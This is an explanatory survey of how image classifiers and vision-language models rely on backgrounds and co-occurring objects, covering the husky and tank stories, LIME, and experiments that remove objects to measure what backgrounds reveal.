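# How object recognition models rely on backgrounds and co-occurring objects

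## What counts as background, context and co-occurrence?

Object recognition is the computer vision task of naming the things in a photograph. Nearly all current systems learn it from example pictures, where objects usually appear in typical settings and near certain other objects. For example, cows often stand on grass, and keyboards often lie in front of monitors. A system trained on such pictures can learn the surroundings along with the object, and researchers have tried many ways to measure how much its answer depends on each.

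The example that later papers keep returning to comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They ran three photographs through ClarifAI, a commercial service that tags pictures and gives each tag a confidence between 0 and 1. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the first tag was "cow" at 0.99, and "pasture" and "grass" had the same confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Another seaside picture was tagged "mammal" at 0.96, but "cow" was again missing from the top five.

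Three pictures and one product from 2018 prove little on their own, but more recent models show the same effect. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five families of recent models and found that all of them scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower on objects among unusual neighbours than on objects among their usual ones.

### Foreground, background and context

The foreground of an image is the pixels of the object that the label names. The background is all the other pixels, including those of other objects unless someone names them separately. The division therefore depends on the label. If a photograph of a man walking a dog is labeled "dog", the man is part of the background.

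In practice, researchers separate objects from backgrounds only roughly. A rectangular box around a cow includes the grass between its legs, while an automatic outline may clip an ear. Even removing an object cleanly can leave information about it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs by their boxes and noticed that the hole still revealed the object's size. A model trained only on foregrounds named the missing object in about 23% of these pictures, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine classes.

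Context is broader than background. It covers everything in an image that can inform a guess about an object without being part of it: the scene, the neighbouring objects, and the object's position and relative size. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), a survey, divides context into semantic context (an object is likely in some scenes and not in others), spatial context (it tends to occupy certain positions relative to other objects) and scale context (its size relative to them stays within a certain range). The position paper *Position* (2024) traces this scheme to a 2010 survey by Galleguillos and Belongie, which built on a 1982 psychological study by Biederman and colleagues.

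Researchers in the field use "context" more loosely than that. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions from the literature, some of which include the time of day, the season, the temperature and prior knowledge, such as knowing that a lion is unlikely in a photograph of a city street. The paper's own category of local context includes the appearance of the object itself. That may suit an engineer who wants to use every available clue, but it doesn't help in asking whether a model uses the object or its surroundings, because a cow's horns would count as context. The narrower definition above keeps the two separate.

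It also makes it possible to define context reliance: the change in a model's output when the context changes and the object does not.

### Why an ordinary test score hides context reliance

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a picture's pixels and returns a score for each possible class. During training, a program gives it a labelled photograph, compares its scores with the label, and shifts the adjustable values slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over the whole collection of photographs, usually many times. No step in this procedure refers to an object. As Xiao and colleagues point out, any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new pictures can improve accuracy, whichever pixels it comes from.

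Researchers then score the model on a test set of pictures not used in training. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard collection for this kind of test, a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 100,000 test images, with one label per image.

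A test set of this kind guards against memorising but not against learning the wrong thing, because it normally comes from the same source as the training set. Researchers split one collection of photographs at random, or gather the test pictures later by the same method. If most cow photographs in the training set show grass, so do most cow photographs in the test set. A model that detected only grass would score well on cows, as long as no other class also appeared on grass.

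In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to the level of guessing when position no longer went with category, because it had learned the shapes' locations rather than their appearance. At least three rules would have fitted the original data equally well (judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller). No number of test pictures from the same source could have distinguished these rules, because doing so requires pictures that break the correlation.

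Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut. A single cue can also be called a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but fails under conditions that matter to the user.

In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge added a task in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the purpose was to test whether algorithms learn the look of the object "rather than its image context". A correct box shows that the program found the object, but the surroundings may still have helped it choose both the name and the place to look.

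### Pictures with several objects

ImageNet's single label suits a picture with one prominent object. Most scenes are not like that, and two other tasks handle them. In multi-label recognition, the model lists every object category present, making a separate yes-or-no decision for each category. An object detector outputs a box, a category and a confidence score for each object it finds. A common rule accepts a detection if the category is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Missed objects lower the detector's recall, and spurious detections lower its precision.

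Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced the main dataset for both tasks, COCO (Common Objects in Context), in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). It contains 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The designers chose 91 object categories, and the released annotations cover 80 of them. An average image contains 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects. Only 10% of the images show a single category, compared with more than 60% in ImageNet's detection set. Lin and colleagues deliberately favoured images with several categories. They wanted pictures in which small or ambiguous objects could be identified only with the help of their surroundings, and they thought models should learn to reason from context.

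When each picture has several labels, a model can correctly identify one object from the presence of another. A blurred grey slab is hard to identify on its own, but Jamali and colleagues note that it is probably a keyboard if there is a monitor behind it and a mouse beside it. The same inference will also lead the model to label a keyboard on a desk that has none.

To study this, researchers need a measure of which objects go together. Counting joint appearances is not enough, because a common category such as "person" appears with almost everything. Co-occurrence therefore means the appearance of two categories in the same image, measured against how often chance would bring them together. Gairola and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

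$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of images that contain category $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. The fraction inside the logarithm compares how often the two categories appear together with how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by $-\log p(a,b)$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that rare and common categories can be compared. Zero means that the two categories appear together exactly as often as expected by chance.

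In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 50 contain a microwave, 10 a toaster and 500 a person. Toaster and microwave appear together in 5 photographs, and person and microwave in 25. By chance alone, toaster and microwave would appear together in only 0.5 photographs on average. The observed count is ten times that, so their NPMI is about 0.43. Person and microwave appear together more often, but only as often as would be expected by chance, so their NPMI is 0. In the actual COCO data, toaster and microwave are a typical pair, toaster and car are an atypical one, and toaster and giraffe never appear together.

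The measure does not account for how many objects there are or where they are. Chance is also defined within one collection, and COCO is not a random sample of the world, because its makers found many of the photographs by searching for pairs of categories, such as "dog + car". The measure also covers only what the annotators labelled. Lin and colleagues restricted COCO's categories to things with clear boundaries and left out "stuff" such as sky, street and grass. A table of co-occurrences between COCO's object categories therefore has no entry for cow and grass, the best-known pairing. Experiments on backgrounds and co-occurring objects overlap in what they study, but neither can replace the other.

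### The models

Five kinds of model recur in this research. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image and, over many layers, combine local patterns such as edges into larger ones. Vision transformers cut the image into small square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) brought them to large-scale image classification. Self-supervised models such as DINO learn from images without labels. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues, 2025) explains that in DINO a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that slowly follows the student. CLIP-type models learn from images paired with captions, and they classify a new picture by finding the class description that fits it best. Models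 that answer in words connect an image-processing network to a language model, so that a user can ask what a picture shows.

These terms overlap because some describe a design and others a way of training. The DINOv3 family includes both transformers and convolutional networks. None of the five has a built-in separation between foreground and background. Training without labels does not obviously remove the influence of surroundings either. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes self-supervised learning as drawing on "the natural co-occurrences of patterns in images", and a cow's outline against grass is one such pattern.

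### Information, use and harm

Discussions of cows and grass often conflate three questions: whether the context carries information about the label, whether a given model uses that information, and whether using it does harm. Answering yes to one does not settle the others, and they require different experiments.

To test whether the rest of a photograph contains information about an object's class, researchers remove the object, train a fresh model on what remains, and see whether it beats guessing on new pictures with the object removed. Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, and their models reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The holes left by the removed objects may explain some of the improvement over guessing, but not most of it. The result is a lower bound on the information available, since a better learner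 might extract more. It does not show how a model trained on whole photographs would behave.

To test whether a particular trained model uses an object's surroundings, researchers can keep the object's pixels and change everything around them. When Xiao and colleagues replaced backgrounds from the object's own class with backgrounds from random classes, models trained on the full ImageNet lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. The cow photographs are not such a test because they show different animals in different light, so something about the beach cows themselves may have caused the tagger's error.

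Researchers also show backgrounds alone to models trained on ordinary photographs. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found that six representative models still named the absent object 13.3% of the time on average, with 1,000 classes to choose from. The models had therefore learned which objects tend to appear in which backgrounds, but they might use that knowledge only when no object is visible. The same paper offers stronger evidence that backgrounds also affect recognition when the object is visible. All 35 models tested became less accurate as the team pasted objects into less and less related backgrounds.

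A model can also fail to use available information. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on images with randomly assigned backgrounds. When tested on backgrounds alone, it scored about 15%, barely above chance, although other models had classified the same backgrounds much more accurately.

The harm from relying on context depends on how the model is used as well as on the model itself. Measuring it requires test pictures from the conditions in which the model will be used, and a judgment of how serious each kind of mistake would be. Beery and colleagues ran this kind of test in their main experiment, which compared performance on pictures from wildlife cameras at familiar and unfamiliar sites. A new site changes the lighting as well as the background, so the test doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the background. Swapping backgrounds isolates that effect, but a ten-point drop in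 accuracy on pictures of insects pasted onto vehicle backgrounds does not predict a ten-point drop in use, where such pictures may never occur.

A model can use context without harm. When the object is small, blurred or half hidden, its surroundings may be the best evidence available, and on a Bayesian account of perception an ideal observer would weigh them too. Calling a cue a shortcut implies that relying on it is harmful, and two users of the same model may disagree about that. Grass is a reasonable cue for cattle when sorting photographs of a single farm, but a bad one when searching a coastline for strays.

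## Where do the husky and tank stories come from, and what do they show?

People often explain shortcuts with two stories. In one, a neural network (the type of adjustable function used in nearly all current image classifiers) learns to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow. In the other, an army trains a network to find tanks, then discovers that it has learned to distinguish the weather instead. The first was a deliberate demonstration and nobody has found a record of the second, though people usually tell both as accidents.

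### The husky and the wolf

The husky experiment comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). The paper introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for showing which parts of an input led a model to its prediction. The researchers deliberately made an unreliable model to test whether such explanations help people notice that a model is unreliable.

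They trained a bad classifier on purpose, choosing 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through Inception, a convolutional network that Google had already trained, and took the output of an early layer, which responds to simple local patterns rather than whole animals. On this output they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. When they ran it on 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

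The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

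| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had already thought of snow, among other guesses. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The explanations are still the most likely reason for the rise from 12 to 25 students. But the experiment tested people, so it doesn't measure how often classifiers learn to detect snow.

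The same paper contains a less famous example that was not staged. A text classifier learned to separate online posts about Christianity from those about atheism and was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

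Singh's talk slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, show a series of wolf and husky predictions with the comment "Only 1 mistake!" and later reveal that the model is a snow detector. By 2017 the writer Evgeniy Nikolaychuk was describing the case as a network that had simply learned the wrong thing, and in his version the dogs stood on grass. Gwern Branwen quotes this version in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and points out that the original researchers had built the fault in deliberately.

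### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its inner workings. For a photograph that the classifier has labeled a wolf, LIME works as follows.

1. A program divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of the patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
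4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original picture.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches were visible. The formula may use only a small number of patches, $K$.
6. It shows the user the patches that raised the probability of "wolf" and greys out the rest.

The formula in step 5 gives each patch a number, and adding up the numbers of the visible patches gives the predicted probability. LIME chooses the numbers $w$ to make this sum as small as possible:

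$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $z$ is an altered copy. The list $z'$ has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one, and $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the copy. $D$ is the distance between the two pictures, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as $D$ grows.

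Suppose a picture is divided into three patches that show an animal, some snow and a tree. If the model's probability of "wolf" is about 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and almost zero whenever it is greyed out, the fitted number for snow will be about 0.9 and the other two will be close to zero. The explanation then shows only the snow. This measures how much the model relies on context in that one picture.

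The method has limits, some of which Ribeiro and colleagues describe. Its explanation applies only to pictures close to the original, and it can be wrong if the classifier responds to combinations of patches that a simple sum cannot represent. The method also cannot explain rules that don't depend on a particular part of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". A network that recognised tanks by the overall brightness of the scene would be another example.

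They also ran LIME on Inception itself, which they had not deliberately biased. For one photograph, the network's top three guesses were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, but LIME traced the wrong answer to the fretboard, which is part of the guitar, not the background. One photograph cannot show that Inception ignores backgrounds, but it is a reminder that the snow detector was not a typical model.

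### The tank story

The oldest printed version that Branwen found is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* by Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992). Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher and already a well-known critic of artificial intelligence. In their version, the army photographs a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks partly hidden behind the trees. A network learns to tell the two sets apart and also succeeds on pictures that the researchers had held back. The researchers then take more photographs to check the result, and the network fails completely. Eventually someone notices that the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one.

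The article calls this "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is another name for work on neural networks) and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus told the story again in almost the same words in a book published the same year, but he left out "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noted in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), so the story reads as fact. An episode of the BBC series *The Machine that Changed the World*, first broadcast in late 1991, also covered the tank failure, and Plex's listing of the episode names Hubert Dreyfus among the interviewees.

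Branwen collected versions from the following 25 years, and they disagree on almost everything. The tanks stand in sunshine in the 1992 version but under cloud in Neil Fraser's 1998 version. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moved the story to the 1991 Gulf War, with flattering photographs of friendly tanks and blurry spy photographs of enemy ones. In that version, the network then controls real tanks, which open fire on overcast days. In N. Katherine Hayles's version (2006), the network compares real tanks with plywood copies. Marvin Minsky's version (2011) attributes the error to two rolls of film that the laboratory had developed differently, rather than to the weather. In Blay Whitby's version (2012), the network relies on the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the tank pictures in the morning and the empty scenes after lunch. One person remembers hearing the story told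 about pigeons in 1984.

The versions also differ in how the network fails. In some, it fails an ordinary test on pictures it did not see in training. In others, including the 1992 version, it passes that test and fails only on photographs taken on another occasion. Only the second group illustrates a shortcut that an ordinary test score would hide.

### Possible origins

Researchers did work on recognising tanks in the early 1960s. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964), by Kanal and Randall of the Philco Corporation, described a system for finding complex targets in aerial photographs by making small decisions about local areas of the image and then combining them. Branwen notes that the number of images they used matches the number given in some tellings of the tank story. In 1991 Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the sponsoring US Army agency to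 classify the final reports, and that the promised funding then went to another group.

Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure. The system may not have been able to make the mistake in the story, because before classification the images went through a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point with its neighbours. This keeps edges but discards overall brightness. Branwen says he finds the paper's account of this step hard to follow, so this evidence is only suggestive.

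The other possible source of the tank story is a recollection that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed in February 2013 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the story. Fredkin wrote that about fifty years earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described training a "random net" to detect tanks. He recalled saying that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggesting that the network had learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

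Fredkin's email is the closest anyone has come to a first-hand source, but it describes an objection rather than a finding. If he remembered correctly, brightness was correlated with the label, but he doesn't mention anyone testing whether the network used it.

Branwen combines the two by proposing that Fredkin heard a talk on Kanal and Randall's work, that others repeated his question as a fact, and that secrecy prevented the researchers from correcting the record. This is plausible but unproven. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and "random net" is an odd description of a system whose layers Kanal and Randall had designed statistically. Others were also working on the problem. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, which the CIA has released, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" and an "Adaptive Learning Program" in its contents. The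 CIA itself was interested in the area during this period, and its *Report on Perceptron* (1963) dealt with an early neural network and automated image recognition.

Some forgotten file could therefore still record a failure like the one in the story. Kaufman thought it more likely that someone had made the story up, partly because even the early versions call it a legend and partly because it lets the listener feel cleverer than the experts. He had also argued that such work could only have taken place five to ten years before 1992, but he withdrew that argument after a reader pointed him to the 1964 paper. Branwen concludes that the events as usually told did not happen. The available evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the story is not based on any documented experiment.

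### Does the failure really happen?

Neither story can show how often models fail this way. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the training pictures for the husky experiment so that snow separated the two classes perfectly, and the tank story provides no data.

Classifiers do fail in this way, though. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers photographed one box of specimens at a time, each box held a single class, and the bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, an image that marks the most influential pixels, showed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects. Dietterich writes that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book". In a 2017 competition to identify fish, an entrant's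 model did well at first but failed on the competition's validation pictures, because it had learned to predict the species from the boat in each photograph.

Branwen accepts such cases but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely standardise the brightness of their training pictures and brighten or darken them at random, which makes brightness a poor cue. They also usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection of pictures. He cites a 2017 test by Henderson and Rothe, who covered parts of a tank photograph before giving it to a standard convolutional network. Covering the treads changed the network's answer, but covering the sky made little difference.

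These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would learn to detect sunshine, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would learn to rely on grass. Brightening a photograph of a cow leaves the pasture in place, and a larger dataset helps only if it includes enough cows elsewhere. Branwen also argues that if the problem were common and serious, people could name many deployed systems that it had made useless. But a model can rely on its surroundings for part of its accuracy without becoming useless, and people rarely tell stories about a partial loss of accuracy. Detecting that loss takes a controlled experiment, such as the background swaps by Xiao and colleagues.

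## How much can a classifier tell from the background alone?

When researchers remove the object from a photograph, a classifier can use both the background and the hole left behind to predict what the object was.

### AlexNet without the objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille tested this in *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), using the 1,000-class ImageNet collection. Boxes marked the labelled object in 544,539 of its 1.28 million training photographs and in all 50,000 test photographs. The researchers painted the inside of every box black. They discarded training pictures in which the box filled more than half the image, which left 289,031, but kept every test picture, even if it was almost entirely black. They then trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on the remaining training pictures.

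The network's top-1 accuracy was 14.41% and its top-5 accuracy was 29.62%, compared with 0.1% and 0.5% for guessing. These figures probably understate how much information the backgrounds contain. The network had less than a quarter of the usual training pictures, and it did better on test pictures in which the object had taken up less of the frame.

Zhu and colleagues also trained one AlexNet on whole photographs and another on objects cropped out by their boxes. They then ran each network on each kind of test picture, with these top-1 results:

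| Trained on | Whole photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects only | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

On the same backgrounds, the network trained on whole photographs scored 3.83%, about a quarter of the background-trained network's score. Normal training had left most of the information in the backgrounds unused. A plausible explanation is that the object is visible in nearly every training picture, so learning to recognize it removes most of the error, and faint clues in the surroundings add little.

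The contrast is probably too large, though, because the network trained on whole photographs had never been given an image with a big black rectangle in it, and the rectangle may have lowered its accuracy. In the opposite test, the background-trained network's accuracy fell to 4.26% on whole photographs, even though these contain all the background pixels it had learned from, which suggests that unfamiliar images can lower accuracy considerably. So the 3.83% partly reflects the network's response to unfamiliar images, and it doesn't show how much the network uses the background when the object is visible.

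Zhu and colleagues measured how much the background adds when a separate network handles the object. They combined the outputs of the object-trained and background-trained networks in a weighted sum, and accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.75%. With a stronger object network, trained on a mixture of cropped and whole pictures, it rose from 61.29% to 62.52%. Both gains were about one percentage point, so either the background mostly duplicated information already available from the object, or a weighted sum is too crude a way to use it.

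To see what the networks had learned, the researchers collected the image patches that produced the strongest responses in a late layer. Many of the object-trained network's patches belonged to particular categories, such as dog faces, while the background-trained network's patches tended to fit many categories at once. For example, one filter in the background-trained network responded to a kind of outdoor scene common to jetties, viaducts and space shuttles, which narrows down the possible categories but doesn't identify the right one.

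### The comparison with people

Few people know all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many breeds of dog, so Zhu and colleagues merged them into 127 broader classes for a comparison with human volunteers. The table shows top-1 accuracy, with top-5 in brackets.

| | Network | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds only | 41.65% (73.79%) | 18.36% (39.84%) |
| Objects only | 75.32% (93.87%) | 81.25% (95.83%) |

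Zhu and colleagues concluded that people classify mainly by the object, while networks put more weight on context. The experiment is too small and too uneven to support that conclusion. The volunteers judged 256 pictures, spending about two minutes on each to give five guesses. Their first guess was right for 47 pictures (18.36%), with a margin of error of about five points either way. That margin cannot explain the 23-point gap between the volunteers and the network, but the difference in preparation could. The volunteers were familiar with the 127 classes, whereas the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled backgrounds with the same black boxes in them.

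It would be fairer to compare untrained volunteers with the network trained on whole photographs, but Zhu and colleagues don't give its 127-class score on backgrounds. If it fell short of the background-trained network by the same proportion as it did with 1,000 classes, it would score about 11%, below the volunteers. This is a rough guess, since the gap might be smaller with broader classes.

The choice of pictures may also have helped the network. The volunteers' 256 pictures covered all 127 classes, with about two pictures per class. The full test set has more pictures of the larger merged classes, and a trained network can learn which classes are common. The result still shows that backgrounds contain clues that people without practice fail to use.

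### How ImageNet-9 removes the object

Xiao and colleagues objected that large black rectangles introduce biases of their own, and designed ImageNet-9 to separate foreground from background more carefully. They used WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, to group 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Too few pictures had bounding boxes to keep the original 370. They included only pictures with exactly one box and discarded pictures at random from the larger classes, which left 5,045 training and 450 test pictures in each of the nine.

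For the versions without objects, they excluded pictures in which the box covered more than 90% of the image. They also checked the test set by hand and removed pictures that showed the object outside the box, for example because an annotator had boxed only one of two dogs.

They then made three kinds of background picture. One has a black box, as in the earlier experiment. Another has a black silhouette traced by an algorithm called GrabCut. For the third, a program finds the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the picture outside the box, repeats it until it covers an area the size of the picture, and fills the box from the result. A dog on a lawn becomes a lawn with a patch of repeated grass.

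Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting, in which a neural network fills a hole in an image with plausible content, because such a network has learned the same associations that the experiment is meant to measure. In their example, the network might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

### What the hole gives away

The researchers trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, on each version of the dataset and tested it on all the others. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy.

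| Trained on | Tiled box | Black box | Black silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds with the same kind of hole | 50.25% | 54.30% | 70.91% |
| Whole photographs | 40.54% | 32.94% | 42.22% |
| Objects on black | 22.59% | 23.58% | 27.90% |
| Objects on randomly chosen backgrounds | 14.62% | 15.33% | 26.72% |

Accuracy in the first row rises as the hole reveals more about the object's shape. A silhouette also leaves more of the real background in place than a box does, so the outline may not account for the whole jump to 70.91%. But the last row suggests that the outline also helps, since the model trained on random backgrounds was close to guessing when the hole was a box but reached 26.72% with silhouettes.

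This is leakage, meaning information about the object that remains after the object is removed. The object-trained model scored 12 points above guessing, but that may understate how much information a box leaks, since a model trained on thousands of images with such holes could learn to use more of it.

Testing the background-trained models on whole photographs gives better evidence that the backgrounds themselves are informative. The model trained on tiled backgrounds scored 49.06%, almost the same as on tiled backgrounds, and the one trained on images with black boxes scored 42.10%. Whole photographs have no holes, so leakage can't have directly produced these scores.

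The second row also shows a much smaller gap between the background information available and the information a model uses than Zhu and colleagues found with AlexNet. A model trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes named 40.54% of the tiled backgrounds correctly, compared with 50.25% for the model trained on those backgrounds. Part of the difference between the experiments comes from how the researchers filled the hole, since the first model's score dropped to 32.94% when the box was black.

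Five models trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet did far worse, scoring between 11.9% and 20.7% on the tiled backgrounds. ResNet-50 scored 17.8%, compared with 43.6% for the same design trained on a larger set of pictures from the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training data explained the weaker dependence on backgrounds, but found little support for either and left the question open.

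Some of the difference may come from the scoring. A model with 1,000 possible answers needs a rule that converts them to the nine headings. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the classes under each heading. A simpler rule takes the top answer and marks it wrong if it is outside the 370 classes that belong to those headings. Under that rule, "seashore" would be a mistake for a picture with the fish removed, and random guessing would score only about 4%, so even 11.9% would be well above chance.

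Masking an object along its outline leaks much more information when the model is strong. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained a modern convolutional network on ImageNet pictures with the object masked out this way. It reached 73.24% accuracy over 1,000 classes, compared with 82.35% for whole pictures. That is five times the AlexNet figure, but it doesn't measure the background alone, because the masks showed the object's shape and location. The researchers had also given the correct label to the program that located the object, so in a crowded scene the hole marked which object the label referred to.

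Two of their other tests show the leak clearly. The model trained on masked pictures still identified 51.34% of the dogs in Stanford Dogs, where the background has no obvious connection with the breed. It scored 73.94% on pictures of 15 ImageNet classes with constant backgrounds, where the hole was almost the only clue left. A follow-up by the same team, *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025), reports that masking by box performed significantly worse than masking by outline. This fits the same explanation, although a box also removes more of the real background.

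### Newer models

Janouskova and colleagues tested SigLIP2, a recent CLIP-type model, on the masked pictures without any further training. On the 15-class test, it named 93.47% correctly, compared with 95.33% for whole pictures. It still named 89.46% correctly when the background was also made constant, which left only the object's outline. For models this capable, a background test that leaves the outline visible is therefore partly a test of recognising silhouettes.

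Bersch and colleagues inpainted the holes left by removing objects. Automatic filling often left duplicated textures or remains of the object, so a person chose the region to remove, repeated the filling where necessary and kept only the backgrounds that looked right, which left 1,137. All 35 of their models scored above chance on these, and the best had the correct class among its top five predictions about 40% of the time. Six of the models, trained on ordinary pictures, averaged 13.3%, close to the 14.41% of the AlexNet trained specially on backgrounds. The comparison is loose, because better models, filled holes and hand-picked backgrounds could each have raised the six models' score.

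As in the AlexNet experiment, backgrounds indicated a group of classes more often than the exact one. Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by how similar their representations were in trained classifiers. When a model's first guess was wrong, it was one of the 25 classes most similar to the true one 25.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% after they shuffled the true labels among the pictures. Other wrong guesses described the scene, such as "valley" for a picture of mountains.

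The worry about insects and flowers also applies to inpainting. Human inspection removes obvious remains of the object, but not an inpainting model's subtle tendency to fill a hole with whatever usually goes there. One safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a different inpainting model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and models describe pictures, did this for 1,306 scenes, and its main findings held. Such agreement makes it less likely that one model's tendencies produced the result, though two models may share them.

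Backgrounds do not always carry information. For the industrial image dataset *ICONIC-444* (2026), researchers covered the objects in a set of almond pictures with plain blue and trained a model on what remained of each picture. The model's error stayed near $\log N$, the value for a model that gives each of $N$ classes the same probability, so it had learned nothing. Models trained with the objects visible scored about 14% on the covered pictures, which the researchers attributed to guessing. The same check would probably have revealed the telltale bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs before anyone relied on the classifier.

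Models that answer in words can be tested by asking whether a picture contains an object, such as a fire hydrant. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) removed objects from the input of three such models, all released in 2024, by deleting the image patches that covered each object. It also sorted the pictures by whether they contained the accompanying object or scene element that most affected the model's answers. The table shows how often each model still answered yes.

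| | 15 ImageNet classes, with cue | Without cue | COCO, with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5% | 20.4% | 34.8% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.7% | 34.6% | 40.0% | 16.4% |

On completely black images, the models answered yes at most 6.6% of the time, so a general tendency to agree explains little of this. Hosseini and colleagues caution that pictures with missing patches are unlike anything in the models' training, which probably raised the error rates. The missing patches may also have revealed the object's outline, if the remaining patches kept their positions. The difference between pictures with and without the cue is better evidence that the models rely on context than the overall error rate is, because both groups had missing patches.

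Newer systems still report things that have been removed from a picture, although the closest recent test removes only part of an object. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models on pictures edited to remove an essential component. All ten scored below 75% at correctly reporting that the component was not visible, and the lowest scored 44%. The strongest clue to the missing part is the rest of the object, which is foreground, so the scores don't measure what these models infer from backgrounds.

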